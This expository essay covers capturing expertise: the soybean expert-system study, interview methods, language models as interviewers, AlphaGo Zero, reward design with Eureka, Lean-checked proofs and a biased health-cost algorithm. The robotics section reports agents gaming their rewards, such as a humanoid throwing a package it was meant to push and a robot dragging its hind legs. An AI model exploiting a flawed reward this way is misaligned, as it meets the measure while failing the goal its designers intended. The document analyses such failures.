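Skilled intuition can also supply measures that no formula yet contains. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how they knew, so researchers took them through particular cases in detail and listed the signs they had responded to. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

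## Rules drawn from experts: soybean disease and early expert systems

Interviewers drew the list of warning signs out of neonatal nurses and wrote it down for other people to use. In the 1970s, computer scientists were trying to write down experts' knowledge for programs to use. An expert system gives advice on a narrow subject, such as which disease a soybean plant has, by applying rules that reflect a specialist's knowledge. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, adds that it must be able to explain its advice in terms the specialist can follow, for instance by displaying the rules it used.

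### From interview to program

An expert system consists of a knowledge base of if-then rules and an inference engine, which is a program that applies them. The engine compares the "if" part of each rule with the known facts of the case, chooses a rule that matches, and carries out the "then" part, which may be to draw a conclusion, give advice or prompt the user with a question. The engine adds any new conclusion to the facts and goes through the rules again. Builders could use the same engine for many subjects, but each subject needed its own rules.

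The rules for early expert systems were written by knowledge engineers, who were computer scientists. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) illustrates their craft with systems for scientific and medical inference. The engineer asked a specialist how they reached their decisions, turned the answers into rules, tried the rules on some cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. This typically took months of intensive effort, according to *Capturing expertise by rule induction* (Bloomfield).

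Feigenbaum called this step "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence", because building an expert system could go no faster than experts could put their knowledge into words. Michie saw two possibilities. Interviews might just be slow, which engineers could tolerate. Or experts might be able to state a smaller share of their knowledge for more complex skills, in which case more time wouldn't help. He reports that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory clearly supported the second possibility, though he gives no figures. He also thought that ten or fewer expert systems were earning money at the time, nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations.

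Michie based his alternative on how experts train apprentices, which is mostly by working through a well-chosen series of examples. A program that learned from examples might acquire the expert's rules without the expert having to state them.

### Two sets of rules for soybean disease

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky at the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One set came from plant pathologists, and a program derived the other from 290 described cases. The study described each plant by 35 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 new cases.

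Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the rules worked in PLANT/ds, which grew out of this research and by then covered 17 diseases with 41 descriptors. They wanted descriptors that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could report from the field without a microscope or training in plant pathology. They distinguished two values of a descriptor only where the difference might change the diagnosis. Leaf spots, for example, could be absent, present with yellow halos or present without them.

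The pathologists described some symptoms as essential to a disease and others as merely confirming it. The engineers turned each description into a score for how well a plant matched the disease:

$$E = 0.8\,\bar{s} + 0.2\,\bar{c}$$

Here s̄ is the average match on the essential conditions and c̄ is the average match on the confirming ones. A condition counts as 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if it doesn't, though some conditions allow values in between, so a disease typical of August can still get partial credit in June.

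Suppose a grower reports a plant in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on their upper surface, and normal rainfall and temperature. The plant meets all the essential conditions for powdery mildew, which are the time of year, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper surface. It meets one of the two confirming conditions, temperature at or above normal, but not the other, rainfall below normal. Powdery mildew therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The plant meets every essential condition for downy mildew except mildew on the lower surface, and downy mildew scores 0.79. The system suggested every disease that scored at least 0.65 and was within 0.2 of the highest score, so it would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, powdery mildew would score 0.64, too low to be suggested.

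AQ11, the program that learned from cases, belonged to a family of methods that start from one case of a disease. They look for a combination of descriptor values that fits this case but no case of any other disease, set aside all the cases it covers, and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting rule lists these combinations as alternatives. One alternative for purple seed stain required normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, but did not include the color purple. This presumably worked because no other disease in the collection produced that combination, and it might fail if another disease were added.

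Michalski and colleagues report these results on 340 test cases:

| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The second row is at least as informative as the first, which is the famous result. The pathologists' rules nearly always listed the right disease, and their lists were only slightly longer than those from the induced rules. Their main weakness was ranking diseases that look alike, which depends on how much each symptom counts. The pathologists had said which symptoms were essential, but the engineers assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Within each group every condition counted the same, so a symptom that distinguishes two kinds of mildew had no more influence than abnormal leaves, which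 both cause.

### What the pathologists supplied to the program

The induced rules also depended heavily on plant pathologists. Michie says they suggested which diseases to include and diagnosed the cases from which the program learned. Two of the four people who wrote the 1983 report worked in the university's plant pathology department. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that AQ11 started with some background knowledge from experts, so the study compared interviewing alone with a mixture of interviewing and learning.

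The program replaced the pathologists only in turning described cases into rules. As in Einhorn's biopsy study, the experts chose the measures and the program combined them. The result therefore concerns fitting and does not show that a program could have decided what to look at on a soybean plant. Michie was keen to replace interviews, but he knew of no one other than the specialist who could say what to measure. He found that experts tended to name too many measures, but the program could discard the useless ones.

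Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease, a commercial rule-learning program, ten points on a plane and asked it to learn which ones lay on the line Y = X. It had only the two coordinates and no descriptor for whether they were equal, so it cut the plane into rectangles and labelled each one "yes" or "no". Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that adding such a descriptor makes the task trivial, and that a person writing rules by hand would face the same limit without it. Both points seem right, and together they make the choice of descriptors more important than the choice between interviewing experts and learning rules from examples.

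Bloomfield also doubted that experts who can't explain their decisions can choose good examples of those decisions. Bratko and Michie answered that the soybean study showed they can. (Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease, as the reply discloses.) But examples labelled by an expert limit what a program can learn. The soybean program learned to agree with the pathologists' diagnoses, so the study could show that it did better than their written rules, but not that it did better than the pathologists themselves. Michie describes a student building a system to forecast the Dow Jones index, who could train it either on a professional forecaster's past predictions or on the index's subsequent movements. Michie expected training on the index's movements to work better.

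### Doubts about the soybean figures

Michie gives different numbers, from a 1976 paper on an earlier version of the study with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. Rules from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time, while the induced rules missed only one plant. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93%, which closed more than half of the gap, before deciding to use the machine's rules as his own reference material. The 93% is too high if he could see which test plants his first rules had got wrong, but he evidently knew more than the first round of questions had brought out.

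In 1991 Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules and couldn't, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. In notes that Bloedorn (1992) circulated in *Soybean data explanation*, she traced part of the problem to the public copy of the data, which differed from the original and contained contradictions. For example, it listed 144 plants as having normal stems but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no".

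Edwards also found two rules that looked wrong. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten cases of the disease in the public file had more than normal. So did ten of 17 in a second file from Michalski's group. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule contradicted the induced rule, and each file supported a different one. Nobody can now tell whether a pathologist was mistaken or an engineer wrote "less" for "more", and the published accuracy would be the same in either case.

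The result for the induced rules is better supported than the result for the experts' rules. The *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the description that accompanies the public data, reports that a different learning program reached 97.1% with the same numbers of training and test cases. Both learning programs had an advantage, though, because they trained on cases from the same collection as the test cases and could learn its peculiarities, while the pathologists had described the diseases in general.

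### What people leave out

Ben-David and Mandel more directly measured the gap between what people do and what they say they do, using each person's own judgements as the standard. They asked business students to grade up to 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four qualities such as teaching method and attitude to students. The students then wrote if-then rules to reproduce their own grades. Of the 39 students who graded the lecturers, only 14 finished writing rules they were satisfied with. The researchers trained learning models on 70% of each student's grades and compared the models with the student's rules on the remaining 30%.

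The rules students wrote to describe how they graded lecturers had an average squared error of 1.27 on a five-point scale. This was worse than giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have had an error of about 0.98, since the standard deviation of the grades was 0.99. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.53. A neural network had an error of 0.32 and did better than the written rules for all 14 students.

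These students had rated lecturers before but weren't experts at it, and the researchers treated their first draft as final, whereas real expert systems went through many revisions. Ben-David and Mandel mention both limits. Experts may also find it harder than the students did to explain their decisions, because practice makes many decisions automatic and people have trouble reporting what they no longer attend to.

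Richard Clark, David Feldon and other educational psychologists have studied this in people who teach skilled work. In a 2012 experiment by Clark, the surgeon Carla Pugh and colleagues, expert trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into an injured femoral artery. Four worked from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through a structured interview. The surgeons who worked unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The structured interview produced a much more complete account, which another surgeon approved. But only one surgeon was interviewed this way, and that surgeon may simply have been better at explaining.

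These omissions matter a great deal for a program because its inference engine can use only the rules it is given. A trainee surgeon who hears an incomplete description can ask a question or watch the operation.

### Better interviews

The surgeons' results support the argument, in the experts' defense, that the interviewers asked the wrong questions. "How do you diagnose downy mildew?" invites a textbook summary. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the unobservable decisions behind skilled work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several of these methods, including thinking aloud and interviews about critical incidents.

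In a think-aloud session, the expert works on a real case and says whatever comes to mind, without stopping to justify it. The interviewer speaks only to keep the expert talking. An analyst then transcribes the recording, sorts the statements by what they contribute (noticing a symptom, forming a suspicion, ruling something out), and looks for sequences that recur across cases. The expert doesn't have to remember or generalise, but a pathologist who recognises a disease at a glance may have nothing to report except its name.

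Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for such cases. The expert first recalls a difficult incident in which experience made a difference. The interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert saw, expected and considered doing instead. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have missed or which fact would have changed the decision. The interviews with the neonatal nurses worked in much the same way. The method's weak point is its reliance on memory, since an expert who knows how the incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were.

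In another technique, the expert compares three cases and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Given plants with downy mildew, powdery mildew and brown spot, a pathologist might say that the first two have mildew growing on them. The interviewer records this as a descriptor and asks about another three cases. Later the expert rates every disease on every descriptor, and a program looks for diseases with the same ratings. If downy and powdery mildew have the same ratings, the program prompts the pathologist for a descriptor that separates them, which might be the side of the leaf the mildew grows on. This method yields descriptors and their values, which experts are good at supplying, and leaves the weights to be fitted from cases.

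*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviewing more than 15 experts in most cases, going through an operation step by step with prompts for errors and missing information, and allowing three to six months. Needing that much time and that many experts would keep the bottleneck in place for most subjects, even if the interviews recovered everything the experts know.

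### Language models as interviewers and observers

A language model can conduct interviews much more cheaply than a person can. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) uses one to question employees and piece together information scattered across an organization. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for the energy industry, records experts as they think aloud or answer structured questions, and stores the results for other staff to search. Both methods still depend on people being able to put what they know into words.

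*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested Michie's alternative, in which the machine learns from what experts do. An earlier research team had collected conversations from online mathematics lessons in which a pupil aged roughly six to eleven makes a mistake, and asked expert teachers to write the replies they would have given. That team also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o, with both the novice tutor's original reply and the expert's, and asked it to describe how the experts think.

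To compare the guides, they first had GPT-4o use each one to reply to 122 new mistakes. They then had people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, between 85 and 99 per group, read a guide and reply to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human.

| Guide | Model's gain over no guide | Novices' shortfall from experts |
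|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

A guide based on the interviews roughly halved the gap between novices and experts. But GPT-4o helped novices about as much with no access to the experts, presumably because its training data already contained plenty of advice on teaching. It did significantly better than the interviews only when given the experts' actual replies, which brought the novices' scores about level with the experts'.

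Cho and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Their own results, though, suggest that the guides' format explains part of the difference. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the conversations into three steps, like the interview guide, novices did no better with its guide than with the experts'. The advantage of its free-form guide for novices was almost entirely in caring, with no significant difference in usefulness. That guide had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement. The four tutors had evidently mentioned encouragement too, but the interview guide listed it only as one of ten possible strategies.

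The scoring also leaves room for doubt. GPT-4o's replies, written with its own free-form guide, scored 0.68 higher than the expert teachers' replies it had learned from. A summary of many experts may be better than one expert on an ordinary day, much as Goldberg's formulas were better than the psychologists they copied. Or GPT-4o may give higher scores to replies that open with praise. Experienced tutors who rated 40 of the replies agreed fairly well about their quality, but nobody measured whether any pupil learned more.

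## Go, simulated robots and checked proofs: tasks scored automatically

A language model had to score the tutoring replies, and nobody could be sure its scores were right. But a short program can reliably determine who won a game of Go, whether a simulated robot has moved a box to its target, or whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. A learning algorithm can then make millions of attempts and score them all without human help, so experts should be easiest to replace in these tasks.

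### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to play it at a superhuman level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its training. One neural network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning. A second learned to predict the winner from games that the first had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations, which also used features of the position that programmers had designed by hand. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international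 titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

DeepMind then tried to do without the human games. In their announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give the reason that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and played only against itself. Its single network takes a position and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by p and v, and this search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The share of simulations that went to each move, π, therefore becomes the training target for p. If the network gave a corner move 30% and the search spent 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the 30% towards 70%. The result of the game, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it becomes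 the target for v. Training minimises

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's moves and the search's, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets.

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

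That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In DeepMind's tests, each of two changes to the network's design added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but was first trained on human games and kept the hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

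| Program | Began from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | no | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master, which still learned from people, is already 1,119 points above Lee. Leaving out human knowledge can therefore explain at most the remaining 327 points, and some of those may come from differences in network size or training time. The experiment is strong evidence that the human games were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

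DeepMind also trained a network of the same design solely to imitate experts. It predicted their moves correctly 60.4% of the time, better than AlphaGo Zero ever did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Michie had expected a similar result in forecasting the Dow Jones index, and thought a program should learn from the index rather than from a forecaster. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then abandoned some of them for new ones. It was slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early.

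### What people still supplied

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" lists the knowledge of Go that Silver and colleagues built into their program. They gave it the rules, including which moves are legal and when a game ends. They encoded the board as a 19 × 19 image, which suits a network designed for pictures, and always showed it from the point of view of the player about to move. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

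DeepMind even had to decide how to define winning. Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a program that starts by playing at random will often stop too early. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which doesn't have this problem, and used Chinese rules for the matches.

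A keen amateur could have supplied everything on this list. Writing the specification for Go requires some knowledge of the game, but nothing close to Lee Sedol's skill.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, concludes from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation they have will stay the same. Built-in knowledge then helps during a single project and is satisfying to add. Over a longer period it stops helping and can get in the way, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

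His examples include the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later discarded their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. The imitation network in Go lost its advantage in less than a day, which fits his account very closely.

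Sutton picked these famous successes, so they can't show how often built-in knowledge keeps helping. In each case, people had already agreed on what counted as success, whether a won game, the words a speaker said, or the object in a photograph, and Sutton doesn't discuss this. He advises against programming in how people think they solve a problem, but he gives no reason to think that computation will reveal which problem to solve.

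*The Bittersweet Lesson* notes that the essay has had a mixed reception. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks within what limits this holds. One plausible limit is that a program must be able to produce and score its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because each one took a few minutes of computing, whereas cheaper chips don't shorten the wait to find out whether a patient recovered.

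### Intermediate rewards written by hand

Simulated robots also have an automatic score, such as whether a box has reached its target. But a robot that moves at random will almost never push a box that far, so an algorithm that receives only this score has little to learn from. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards, for instance for getting closer to the box. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every extra component gives the model another thing to exploit.

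Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To test how well this method works, they gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour with a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

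Only 47% of the participants wrote rewards that favoured the right behaviour wherever the food and water were. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by hungry only, thirsty only and both, and set the rewards at 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1 in that order.

Each of these rewards looks reasonable on its own, but the algorithm adds them up over time, which makes drinking forever and never eating the best policy. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the other, an average of 0.17 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the farthest it can be on the smaller grid. If the agent is lucky and reaches the food before getting thirsty, it collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, gains about 10 while it eats, and loses 9 walking back thirsty. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and on about six trips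 in ten it gets thirsty before it arrives. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that rewards can overfit the algorithm used to tune them. Of 22 participants whose rewards could be compared, 15 had tried and dropped a reward that, under at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. One dropped reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps, while the submitted reward did so for about 1,000. The participants weren't necessarily wrong to drop these rewards, because the researchers had offered a bonus for the best agent trained with the participant's own choice of algorithm.

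Their larger experiment is more convincing. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. When they changed how heavily the algorithm discounted future rewards, or how fast it learned, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (rank correlations of .04 to .12). All this comes from one toy problem, but a harder one would probably leave more room for error.

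These participants were machine learning experts, and the subject matter was trivial, since everyone knew the agent should eat. They made mistakes when they turned that knowledge into numbers.

### Intermediate rewards written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this job to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. They gave it a simulator's source code and a short description of a task, and it wrote 16 reward functions as computer programs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a robot with each one, and a fitness function scored the trained robots. GPT-4 then received the best program, together with a log of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. With five rounds and five fresh starts, this came to 400 reward functions per task. The search looks for

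$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F\big(A(R)\big)$$

where A(R) is the behaviour that the robot learns from reward R, and F is the fitness function.

The researchers compared GPT-4's rewards with those written by the specialists who had designed the tasks. Across 29 tasks and 10 types of robot, GPT-4's rewards did better on 83% of tasks, though the breakdown by task suggests that this figure includes some ties. The specialists had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But GPT-4 benefited from a search that kept the best of 400 attempts, more than most people would write by hand, judged by the same measure as the final comparison.

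People had written F. For the 20 tasks that used two robot hands, it recorded only whether the robot had succeeded. The experts had therefore defined how to recognise the goal, and GPT-4 replaced them in finding a reward that leads to it.

On every task the researchers tried, starting the search from a specialist's reward instead of from nothing gave a better result than either the specialist or GPT-4 had achieved alone. The researchers suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at building a reward from them. Dawes reached a similar conclusion about choosing and combining measures, but the researchers' explanation is a guess based on a few tasks.

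The same paper includes a case where F left something out. A simulated humanoid learned to run using a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's written comments. It ran a little slower than the version with the highest fitness, but its gait looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### Robots that succeed in the wrong way

In the three years since Eureka, much of the work has been about F, the measure of success. Some systems still need people to supply it. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), for example, scores each candidate reward by measures of network performance. Other systems try to replace the human-supplied measure. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model derive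 a measure from a written description of the task. Their system did as well as Eureka or better, but its typical reward failed, so it needed many runs to find a good one.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried a harder test. They asked for a driver that would win races in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, while obeying the rules and being a good sport. Sportsmanship has no known formula, so a model that could interpret video and driving data compared pairs of trained drivers and picked the best. One of the researchers then wrote comments on that driver for the next round. The standard to beat was GT Sophy, a superhuman driver whose reward had taken reinforcement-learning experts and game designers a long time to develop.

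With the researcher's comments, the drivers from all ten runs stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. The model was nearly as good as a person at picking the better driver. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. So the person probably contributed most by saying what was wrong with a driver and how to fix it. The rewards came from GPT-4o, and newer models may need less help. People also chose the limits, using GT Sophy's driving as the standard.

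Two papers from 2026 show what goes wrong when F is too simple. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package and pushing it gently to a target. Eureka found a reward that taught the humanoid to throw the package, which counted as a success. Their system uses a model to score videos of the robot on each part of the instruction and revise the reward. It succeeded about as often as Eureka, and GPT-4.1 rated its videos as following the instructions more closely.

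*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot can earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind ones. The paper treats the right behaviour as something a person recognises but hasn't written down, and uses a video model to estimate it. Human viewers preferred ROOT's robots to those from earlier systems in 51–63% of comparisons, a modest improvement on average. The systems differed more on the canter, a more complicated gait. The test for it compared the robot's footfalls with those of a real canter, so whoever wrote it had to know that pattern. Eureka scored 0.8% and ROOT 70.5%, but two other earlier systems scored 67.8% and 70.8%.

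### Proofs checked by Lean

Automatic scoring is unusually reliable in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small program at the language's core, the kernel, checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. A language model that often makes mistakes can keep trying until the kernel accepts a proof.

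In 2026 AI systems used automatic proof checking to settle some very hard questions. In September OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) draws attention to the accompanying Lean proof. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom produced one for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with no special training can verify their own papers with the help of a commercial AI model.

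The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, says the first thing to ask about such a proof is whether the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the paper. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The post gives a short Lean version stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

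That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone had accidentally restricted n to multiples of four, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat knew in the seventeenth century.

An expert can usually spot such slips in two lines of code, but many theorems take far more than that to state. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system, including those of all the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no general family. The Xena post reports that its writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof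 went through. This is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a real group, because the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result. The Lean check was also partial in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026),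 Lean checked one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to the accompanying papers, there are infinitely many, but the Lean result doesn't establish that.

Someone also has to run the check, which can take a lot of memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it, and declining to vouch for it until it compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores lent by Anthropic. Lean has also had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its kernel, so the score is not quite perfect, though it is much harder to fool than a grader model.

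Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving, because it checks a proof that 7 + 5 = 12 the same way it checks a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had posed all the famous problems above, some of them decades or centuries earlier, so these results don't test whether an AI system could choose good problems. Deciding what to formalise involves similar choices. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, and they support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean. But they expect a rushed effort to do lasting damage.

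As in Go and robotics, people set the goal and the programs then searched for a solution. The expertise needed to set the goal varies greatly. An amateur can state the rules of Go, and anyone can see that a robot has thrown a package it was supposed to push, but very few people can tell whether 5,600 lines of code define the sporadic groups correctly.

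## Health-care cost as a stand-in for medical need

A badly chosen goal can be hard to notice, especially when nobody checks the outcome that people actually wanted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a case in American health care, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find the patients who most needed extra help. The algorithm accurately predicted each patient's health-care costs, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

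### What the algorithm predicted

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses attention from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide whom to consider for them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an algorithm gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its label, the number it learned to predict,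 was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

A hospital wants to know which patients would benefit most from the programme. This is hard to determine because it requires comparing how each patient would do with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers use cost instead. Cost and illness are closely correlated because sick people receive more care on average, and insurers already record every patient's costs. The programmes are also partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients seem to offer the largest savings.

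### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims and medical records. They then compared Black and white patients who had the same score. By their definition, a score R is free of racial bias with respect to an outcome Y if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

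which means that at any given score the average outcome is the same for both groups. They checked this for cost and then for health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who saw only the first two rows would probably have approved the algorithm. The third row shows that, at the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

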